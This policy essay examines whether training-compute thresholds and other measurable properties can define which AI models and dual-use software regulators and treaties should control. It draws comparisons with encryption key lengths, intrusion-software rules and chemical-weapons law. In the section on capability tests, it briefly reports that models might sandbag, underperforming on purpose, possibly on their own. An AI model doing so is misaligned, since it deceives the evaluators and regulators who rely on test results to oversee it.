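*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models regulators should examine first. Like the MIRI drafters, Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate compute before training starts and that outsiders can check it. They add that developers have a financial reason to get the estimate right, and that a data-centre company can check it without seeing the training data or the model's design. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies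 and universities.

The most important argument for a compute threshold is that compute correlates with capability, so a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold normally gets a weaker model, at least while its methods stay the same. A capability test would be easier to cheat, because the developer could train the model to do badly on the test questions while keeping the underlying ability.

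More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors bring more ability, and more ability makes harm more likely, but none of these three steps is exact. The first, which scaling laws describe, is the most regular. For the second, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites the early versions of GPT-3, which could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Part of this jump may come from how answers are scored. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the share of five-digit answers it gets entirely right rises from 3 to 59 per cent. But someone who needs the right answer will still notice a sudden change.

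The third step depends on the rest of the world, since a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if companies have already used similar models to repair their software. It also depends on the field. Specialised biological models use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, which helps explain why Biden's executive order set their threshold at 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good measure for such tools, because data quality matters more and researchers know little about how the tools improve with scale.

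For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify regulators, test the model and take a few precautions, and the test results would determine what else it had to do. They also think that stricter duties need better evidence and, other things being equal, a higher threshold. The MIRI draft agreement instead combines a stricter rule with a lower threshold. It bans training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which EU law starts to require systemic-risk assessments. The drafters chose this approach because they think a test may come too late. MIRI also expects compute to track capability better under the agreement than it does now, because the agreement would restrict research into better methods.

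### Capability that doesn't come from a larger run

The AI researcher Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises real difficulties but overlooks how a threshold works as a filter. Their reply is convincing for a notification duty, where a mistake results in some paperwork, but not for a treaty that relies on the threshold to keep dangerous models from being built.

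Better data is one way to get more capability from the same compute. Developers used to train on large amounts of unfiltered web text but now use heavily filtered, often synthetic text chosen for particular tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most recent gains. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released five years later, which took about the same training compute but scores much higher on a widely used test of general knowledge. Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

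#### Post-training and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) suggests that post-training can improve a model even when total training compute falls. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

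Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. A compute threshold between those totals would cover only the more expensive of two equally capable models.

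The real thresholds had a similar problem. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed them, even though some models trained with more compute were no better than these.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count post-training compute, because it was usually only about 1 per cent of the compute used in the first training run. That advice has held up poorly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace it would grow from 1 per cent of the first run to 100 per cent in eight months, although Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year. Heim and Koessler were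 closer on how much post-training improves capability. They cited estimates that it could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, and suggested a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements.

GPT-5 weakens the case for using compute to measure capability but doesn't refute it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because it faced pressure from competitors and the new methods were still hard to apply to larger models. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

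#### Computation at the time of use

A user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and have a program select the best. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is about one 450-millionth of the training compute in the earlier worked case, and the count does not include it.

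Repetition helps most when success is easy to recognise, as it often is in hacking. If a model breaks into a computer system in 2 per cent of its attempts, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that extra computation during use could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. It adds that the gains level off until engineers find ways to use more computation, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Counting this computation toward the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on what each customer does with the model. An inspector would have to monitor use as well as training, and the developer couldn't know in advance whether the model would cross the threshold.

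### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers agree that algorithmic improvements are quickly reducing the training compute needed for a given capability, but their estimates of the rate differ widely.

The older standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. They fitted a statistical model to data from 2012 to 2023. The estimate excludes gains from post-training, and the data end before reasoning models appeared.

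*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and relates it to compute:

> capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from ten times as much compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, and then calculated b for other models. If b rises over a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 10^(rise in b ÷ k). The main result is that this factor is six. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k changes the factor a lot. With the same rise in b, halving k would raise it to 36, and doubling k would lower it to about 2.4.

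A simpler method is to choose a capability level and track how the least compute anyone has needed to reach it changes over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for 2023 to 2025, using scores from an index that averages ten tests. It fits a line for each of twelve score levels. The median fall in required compute is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60-fold. These figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that somebody has already achieved. Reproducing a capability is often easier than achieving it first, because developers can copy the methods and train on the earlier model's output.

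A single model can distort such lines. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one score level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute, but training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16.

A direct comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a roughly 40-fold fall per year in the training compute needed for a given capability. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to use, so some of the compute saved in training is needed to run it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* treats this as a minor problem for catastrophic risks,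 and cites a study in which a successful software attack cost about $24 in computation. A critic in the comments replies that the cost of use matters for economically useful tasks, and that newer models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at the tests. The critic still accepts that a threefold fall per year is too low for catch-up. For the next year, the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold and the author predicted 20-fold.

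| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Statistical model, first run only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Capability scale and Llama models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, check | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | Later models that match earlier ones |
| MIRI, catch-up | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (weighted) | Mostly 10 to 100, depending on the models included | Least compute at each score level |
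| MIRI, author's overall view | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Judgement |
| Epoch AI, author's overall view | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Judgement |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable because they measure different things. The Epoch AI author, who worked on some of these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a severalfold annual fall is likely, because different methods support it. Even at the lowest central estimate, a fixed cap becomes much looser within a few years, and drafters can't predict how much looser.

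#### What a fixed cap admits

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap gives as much capability as a run of g^t times the cap would have given at the start. The table applies this to the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows when a run at the cap would match the capability of Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the cap had begun when Grok 4 was released.

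| Fall per year | Equivalent compute after two years | Multiple of the cap | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 36 | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 256 | 2.2 years |

At the middle rate, a legal run after two years would produce a model that would once have taken more compute to train than GPT-4. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, inspectors also have to monitor more and more computing power to catch training to a given level of capability. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the lowest of the three rates, the parties would have to reduce that limit to fewer than two H100s after two years to give the same protection.

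These rates come from years when developers kept making their training runs larger, and progress under a cap might be slower. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements help more at larger scales, part of the measured progress came from larger runs, which a cap would prevent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also notes that some changes bring little benefit, or even do harm, at small scale. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their results may not hold for a cap a million times higher.

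The 16-fold rate comes partly from developers training small models on the output of large ones, which can't take the small models far beyond the large ones. Since the MIRI draft lets people keep existing models, new legal models might approach the best pre-treaty models quickly and then improve more slowly. The parties shouldn't count on this slowdown, because AI systems that can do AI research might find better methods.

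### How many models a fixed threshold covers

Growth in the largest training runs causes the opposite problem for a threshold that triggers only reports and tests, because more and more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶, with a range of 45 to 148. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. The paper projects the total compute that developers will use for training and divides it among runs of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years.

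The forecast has not yet been properly tested. It reproduces past counts well enough, but the researchers fitted it to those same years, and the study's actual counts stop in April 2025. MIRI puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 by mid-2025. From there, the total would have to grow by about 63 per cent a year to reach the forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. That seems possible, but the forecast would be too high if more developers concentrated on smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

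Heim and Koessler explain that regulators would have reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Better methods let developers build a worrying model with less compute than the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But these methods and cheaper chips also bring a given capability within reach of more small companies, and a lower threshold would burden many of them. Regulators could justify raising the threshold if tests showed that the models just above it were harmless.

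### Other kinds of threshold

#### A fraction of the largest run

The parties could set the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth, instead of at a fixed number. If the largest run were Grok 4's, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model would fall just below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. The workload would therefore stay fairly stable, which suits an agency with a fixed staff.

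A threshold set relative to the largest training run can't serve as a cap, because every record run would raise it. A company could free its smaller models from inspection by training one enormous model of little use. Inspectors would also need to know how much compute the largest run in the world used, a figure that many companies keep secret. If they missed that run, they would set the threshold lower than the parties had agreed.

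#### Capability tests

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger than compute does, but they are much harder for inspectors to carry out. Inspectors would need the finished model, specialists in fields such as virology and hacking, and enough chips to run long tests. They would also have to train the model further, since a user might do so later and bring out abilities that the first test didn't show. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A developer might also make its model underperform on purpose, a practice called sandbagging, and some models might do this on their own. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not prove that it lacks one.

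Some companies use a measure between compute and capability, called effective compute. They multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become six times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 6 × 10²⁴. This would correct for the fact that a fixed cap allows more capability as methods improve, but inspectors would have to know how efficient each developer's methods were, which is a valuable trade secret. They would also have to agree on the efficiency gain, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

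#### Spending and developer size

A threshold could apply to the developer instead of the model. California and New York, for example, impose heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. To check a revenue threshold, inspectors would mainly need audited accounts. But a state laboratory, or a new company with rich investors and no customers, could train a dangerous model with little or no revenue.

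Spending on research would be a better measure than revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. A threshold based on spending would include those experiments, along with failed runs and teacher models, and would avoid many disputes over what counts toward a model's FLOP total. But it would also cover a large company that does only harmless work, and accountants in different countries would have to value computing power in the same way, including chips that a company already owns or a government supplies for free.

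A limit on the cost of a training run would weaken faster than a limit in FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, the cost of that capability falls almost fourfold a year. Over two years, the cost would fall about 15-fold and the compute ninefold.

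#### Several criteria together

Under EU law, the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even below 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its size, data, capabilities and number of users. Heim and Koessler favour using compute first and capability tests afterwards, and would consider adding the number of users to catch models on which many people depend. Under this approach, inspectors could check chip records for every large run and save the expensive tests for the few models that cross the threshold. They would learn the number of users only after release, too late to help them decide whether training should begin.

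A treaty that covered only models with both high compute and a dangerous test result would let developers avoid it by missing either criterion. NVIDIA avoided the 2022 chip rule by making chips that met only one of its two conditions. If either criterion were enough, inspectors would cover more of the dangerous models but would have to test many more harmless ones.

If inspectors tested only models above a compute threshold, they would miss small models that had become dangerous through better data or post-training. They could catch some of these by testing a random sample of models below the threshold. They could also set a lower compute threshold for models trained to reason at length, since those gain the most from extra computation at the time of use. To apply the lower threshold, they would need to see the developer's post-training records as well as the chip logs.

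## Defining dual-use software

Limits on training compute apply while a developer is making a model. The finished model is a file that is hard to track. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter is 140 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two minutes. The sender still has the original, so inspectors can't detect a leak by checking for missing material, as they do with plutonium. Drafters can't measure software by weight, so they have to find another property to measure or do without a numeric threshold. Encryption is the main case in which governments found a property to measure.

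### Encryption: counting the bits in a key

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and shops depend on it, but it also hides messages from intelligence agencies. In a symmetric system, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble, the key is a string of binary digits. An attacker who knows no better method has to try the keys one by one:

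> possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of trying every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 56-bit key in about nine days, but would have needed six and a half years for every 64-bit key and about 10²⁰ years for every 128-bit key.

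That December the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement set their main threshold at 56 bits. *Information Security*, part of their 1998 control list, gives separate thresholds for asymmetric systems, which use two mathematically related keys. An attacker can break these systems by solving a mathematical problem instead of guessing the key, so the same number of bits gives less protection. The threshold is 512 bits for systems that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and 112 bits for those that use elliptic curves. The second figure is twice 56 because the best general attack on an elliptic curve takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, and the square root of 2¹¹² is 2⁵⁶. BIS's *Key Length* gives the same three thresholds for current US controls.

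The list also excludes parity bits from the key length. These extra digits let a computer check a key for errors. The Data Encryption Standard, then the US government's standard encryption method, stored its key as 64 bits, of which eight were parity bits, so it counted as 56 bits and stayed just within the limit.

Key length made a good threshold because it is part of a program's design and is the same in every copy. An official can check it by examining the product, without asking who will use it. It also measures, at least roughly, how hard it is to read an encrypted message, which was what intelligence agencies cared about. The measure fails when a program's keys are too predictable. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming error limited the Debian operating system to about 32,000 different keys of any given type and size, so an attacker could try them all regardless of their length.

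#### Exclusions that outgrew the number

The members excluded many products from the start. The 1998 list didn't cover encryption used only for authentication (proving who someone is) or digital signatures, equipment limited to banking, mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, or similar cordless phones with a range below 400 metres. Under the mass-market exclusion, a product was free of controls if shops sold it without restriction, customers could install it without much help and couldn't easily change its encryption, and its symmetric keys were no longer than 64 bits. A general note excluded software in the public domain. Similarly, BIS lists publicly available encryption items as outside US export regulations. Requiring a licence for a program that anyone can download mainly burdens the people who apply for one.

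Wassenaar later dropped the 64-bit cap from its mass-market exclusion, and the United States followed in 2002 with BIS's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations*. The United States kept 64 bits only as a threshold for a procedural requirement. Under an older version of its regulations, a company had to register with BIS or ask it to classify a mass-market product with longer symmetric keys before the product could leave the stricter controls.

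In 2009 the members went further and removed controls on many products in which encryption is ancillary to the main function (BIS, *Identifying Encryption Items*). A later reorganisation limited the main entry to "cryptography for data confidentiality". According to the UK government's *Notice to exporters 2018/03* (2018), this change was meant to preserve the existing scope, and most of the functions the new wording excluded, such as authentication, were already outside the controls.

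The 56-bit threshold has been in place for almost three decades, but it distinguishes few products. Ordinary products now use keys of 128 bits or more, so nearly everything that encrypts data exceeds it. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mostly on the exclusions, which are defined in words rather than numbers. The members could keep the same number because they kept revising the text around it.

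### Intrusion software: a definition by function

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls related to "intrusion software", after journalists and researchers had reported that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The members defined intrusion software by what it does. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

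The controls applied to the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They didn't apply to the intrusion software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would then have exported it.

Security researchers objected that the definition covered their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real, and sends the program to the manufacturer with an explanation. If the manufacturer is abroad, sending the explanation might count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The public-domain exclusion made the problem worse, because a researcher might need a licence to report a flaw privately to the manufacturer but needed none to publish it where criminals could read it.

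When BIS proposed a US version of the controls in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because moving exploits across borders was legally difficult. Defenders of the controls could reply that the phrase "specially designed" excluded most ordinary tools and that licensing officials would have no interest in a bug report, but a researcher would have had to rely on that restraint or pay for legal advice.

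BIS shelved its proposal, and the US government renegotiated the text with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also replaced "operation of, or communication with" intrusion software with the narrower "command and control", and exempted some software that only delivers authorised updates. The US version took effect in March 2022.

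The revised text protects the researcher based on who receives the information and why it is sent. Explaining a flaw to the people who will repair the phone is exempt, but giving the same explanation to a spyware company may need a licence. The members thus added a purpose test to what had started as a description of function.

The obvious measurements don't help define dual-use software. An exploit can be a few lines long, and a shorter one isn't safer. The scale of use is easier to count, since spyware companies have charged customers by the number of phones they can monitor at once. A licensing authority could treat a contract for ten phones differently from one for 10,000. But those ten phones may belong to the ten leading journalists in a small country, and the seller can raise the limit later.

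A description also gives the government that applies it wide discretion. In 2015, after the controls had taken effect in Italy, the government there licensed the spyware company Hacking Team to export to many countries, then revoked the licence the next year. The description also misses general-purpose AI models that can write exploits, because they aren't specially designed to do so, even if they do it better than a tool that the controls cover.

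### Model weights: a number that isn't in the file

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control exports of model weights, the values of a model's parameters, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence, although companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could generally have used an exception.

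A model's weights don't contain a record of the compute used to train it, so an official can't find that figure by examining the file, the way they can find an encryption program's key length. Suppose one company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and another trains a model of the same design on 15 trillion. The first uses 4.2 × 10²² FLOP and the second 6.3 × 10²⁴, but both files are 140 gigabytes. Tests would probably show which model was better, but not how many FLOP were used to train either one. Officials would need the developer's training records and some way to connect them to the file.

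Inspectors could use a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, to link an exported model to a declared training run. They would record the hash at the training run and later compare it with the hash of the exported file. A match would prove that the files were identical, but a smuggler could easily avoid a match because changing a single weight produces a different hash. To recognize an altered copy, inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves, so they would need a copy of the weights that the control was meant to protect.

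#### The exclusion of open weights

BIS didn't control open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. US export rules already excluded published information, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. The exclusion was practical, but it meant that a company needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer and didn't need one to publish them to the whole world.

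Commercial developers have a reason not to exploit an exemption for published weights, because publication also gives the weights to their competitors. But a treaty party that wanted to help an ally barred from training its own model could publish one and describe the release as a contribution to science. A treaty that controlled transfers of weights would therefore have to cover first publication, even if it exempted models already published. The drafters could expect the same objections that security researchers raised in 2015, since many academics study models by examining their weights.

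Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS objected to the burdens on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. It did not object to the 10²⁶ threshold. Nobody had to apply the threshold to a real transfer, so the rule's history doesn't show whether officials could have enforced it.

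### Biological and chemical design tools

In Biden's executive order, the lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, meaning the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. The use of a precise threshold therefore depended on a qualitative term. A developer that trained a model on nine trillion letters of DNA and ten trillion tokens of ordinary text could argue that the model was trained mainly on text and that the general threshold of 10²⁶ applied. The order didn't specify whether to compare tokens, file sizes or the compute spent on each kind of data.

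The threshold separated models by size more than by danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, a thirtieth of the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute published in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters. By the usual formula, its training took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 22 times the threshold, but Trump had revoked the order by the time it was published.

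Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on such viruses. A list of excluded genomes seems more closely tied to the danger than a count of training operations, and an inspector could check the training data against it. But the model's weights are public, so someone with the missing genomes could train it further on them, probably with a small fraction of the original compute.

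#### Does the Chemical Weapons Convention cover software?

A program is neither a toxic chemical nor a precursor, so it doesn't meet the main part of the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon. The part on specifically designed equipment might cover software that steers a spraying drone, but would be hard to apply to software that only proposes molecules.

The Convention does cover what people do with the software. Under Article I, states may not develop chemical weapons or assist anyone in doing so. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, an opinion article, argues that any use of AI to pursue these goals would in principle fall under Article I. That reading is sound, since the provision applies whatever tools a weapons programme uses. But it gives inspectors nothing to look for until somebody has a prohibited goal. A company that sells design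 software to drug manufacturers has no such goal, and neither do most of its customers.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, asked a group of 15 experts to study the problem. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group recommends keeping a list of companies that offer software for planning chemical syntheses, with special attention to tools that the public can use without an identity check. The OPCW would then try to alert these companies to the risks. According to OPCW (2025), the group had also discussed working with developers of generative AI to watch for misuse, such as requests to generate scheduled chemicals.

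The group also wants a list of warning signs, and suggests unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and the rapid design of new precursors. Applying these descriptions takes judgement, because a drug chemist working on a new class of painkiller might produce several of these signs in an ordinary week.

A compute threshold would be a poor way to define dual-use software. The OPCW cites a study in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it searched for toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours on the researchers' own server, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known warfare agents. An H100 at full speed performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, far below any threshold that governments have considered. The researchers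 didn't make any of the molecules, and predicting that a molecule is toxic doesn't show how to make it. But the example shows that switching from a permitted use to a harmful one can take very little computation.

#### A threshold for the output

A regulator could instead set a threshold for what the software produces. Toxicologists measure acute toxicity by the dose that kills half of the test animals, and software can now estimate that dose from a molecule's structure. A design tool could withhold any molecule with an estimated lethal dose below a set value. This would partly solve the problem with Jogalekar's proposed threshold for biological effect, because nobody would have to test the compound first.

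Errors in toxicity estimates limit how well such a filter would work. The OPCW describes one set of models that averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic compounds that a model identifies and the share of harmless ones that it clears. If a filter achieved 87 per cent on both and screened 100,000 proposed molecules, of which 100 were dangerous, it would stop 87 of the dangerous ones, miss 13, and block nearly 13,000 harmless ones. A company would soon want to switch it off, and anyone running an open-source tool on their own computer could do so at once.

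The experts also see cloud laboratories, where robots carry out chemical experiments on instructions sent over the internet, as a place for controls. A customer can design a molecule with AI and have it made without buying the ingredients, so inspectors who track purchases may see only part of the activity. However, the laboratory can check the customer's identity and keep a record of each order. The report cites a count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories, few enough for regulators to deal with each one individually.

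### AI research and the list of approved techniques

A compute cap allows more capable systems as researchers find better methods, so the MIRI draft agreement also restricts that research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery of that size could undermine the cap with little warning.

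Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capability or dramatically reduce the computing resources required
- methods for training a model outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
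- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and make it available to the division. They would have to prohibit Banned Research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division would also answer questions from researchers who don't know which class their work belongs to.

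If a mathematician found a way to multiply large tables of numbers with 10 per cent fewer operations, every AI model would be cheaper to train, because training consists largely of such multiplications. The discovery would also help engineers who model bridges or the weather. The division would have to decide whether a 10 per cent saving is "dramatic". Scher and colleagues also leave some uncertainty about techniques that don't change a model's parameters. They exclude prompting and other such techniques from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, but in their notes on Article VIII they write that the ban must cover advances in inference, the running of a finished model. A better way to make a model check its own answers could therefore be allowed under the first passage and banned under the second.

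The parties could try to replace "dramatically" with a number, for example by restricting any method that reduces the compute needed to reach a given test score by more than a fifth. But nobody knows how large the reduction is until someone has done the research, and the reduction in a small experiment may differ greatly from the reduction at full scale. Such a threshold could help the division decide whether to allow publication, but not whether a project should begin.

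#### Scientific freedom

The vagueness matters more here than in an export rule, because the draft requires governments to punish researchers who break the ban. Cautious scientists might abandon permitted work because they can't tell where the boundary is. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary and hope the harm outside AI would be negligible.

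The precedents Scher and colleagues cite give them mixed support. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. The government tried to enforce this in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States used its arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996. That precedent is discouraging for their purpose because opponents printed encryption code in a book, which the rules didn't cover, and readers abroad scanned it back into their computers. In 1999 a US appeals court panel also held that source code could be protected speech, although the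 full court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

Nuclear weapons research also needed rare materials and large facilities, while much AI research needs a few people and a computer. The drafters therefore propose monitoring researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they are employed and place auditors in some organisations. Monitoring 5,000 people may be feasible, but the drafters estimate that tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The monitoring proposal is also the part of the draft that most resembles surveillance of scientists.

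#### A list of what is allowed

The Coalition Technical Body would maintain the AI Technique Whitelist, the approved list that inspectors would use for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

The chemical schedules don't cover a new agent until the parties add it, whereas the whitelist forbids any new method in larger runs until the technical body adds it. Inspectors therefore don't have to judge whether a new method is dangerous, but harmless innovations also have to wait for approval. A hospital that found a better way to train a model on X-ray images could use it in a small run, but would need approval before using it in a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP.

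The effect of a list of permitted methods would depend largely on its wording. If it included "gradient descent", which means adjusting parameters step by step to reduce error, it would allow almost every method in use and many that researchers haven't discovered yet. If it specified each formula and setting, developers would need permission for routine adjustments. Inspectors would also have to recognise an unlisted method in unfamiliar code, where a programmer could hide it under the name of a listed one. They might do better to run part of the code and check whether the model improved faster than expected from the listed methods.

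### Which properties can carry a number

Parameter count has the advantage as a threshold that an inspector can read it from the weights file, but it is a weak guide to capability. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the more capable gpt-oss-20b. A limit on parameters would also encourage developers to train smaller models for longer. The count is more useful for checking a developer's declared FLOP, because inspectors can use the two numbers to work out roughly how many training tokens there should be, and ask to see them.

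| Property | Where an inspector would look | How well it tracks the harm | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key length | The program | Closely, unless the program is flawed or chooses keys badly | Number |
| Training compute | Chip logs and developer's records | Loosely, and less well as methods improve | Number, if inspectors can monitor training |
| Parameter count | The weights file | Poorly | Number, as a check on declared compute |
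| Estimated toxicity of a proposed molecule | A second program's estimate | Fairly well, with many false alarms | Number, to select cases for review |
| Ability to break into devices | The program's behaviour | Closely, but defenders need the same ability | Description of function and purpose |
| Contents of training data | The data | Fairly well, until someone trains the model further | List of excluded data |
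| Training method | The training code | Unknown for new methods | List of approved methods |
| Research results | Papers, code and interviews | Unclear until the work is finished | Description, with a body to interpret it |

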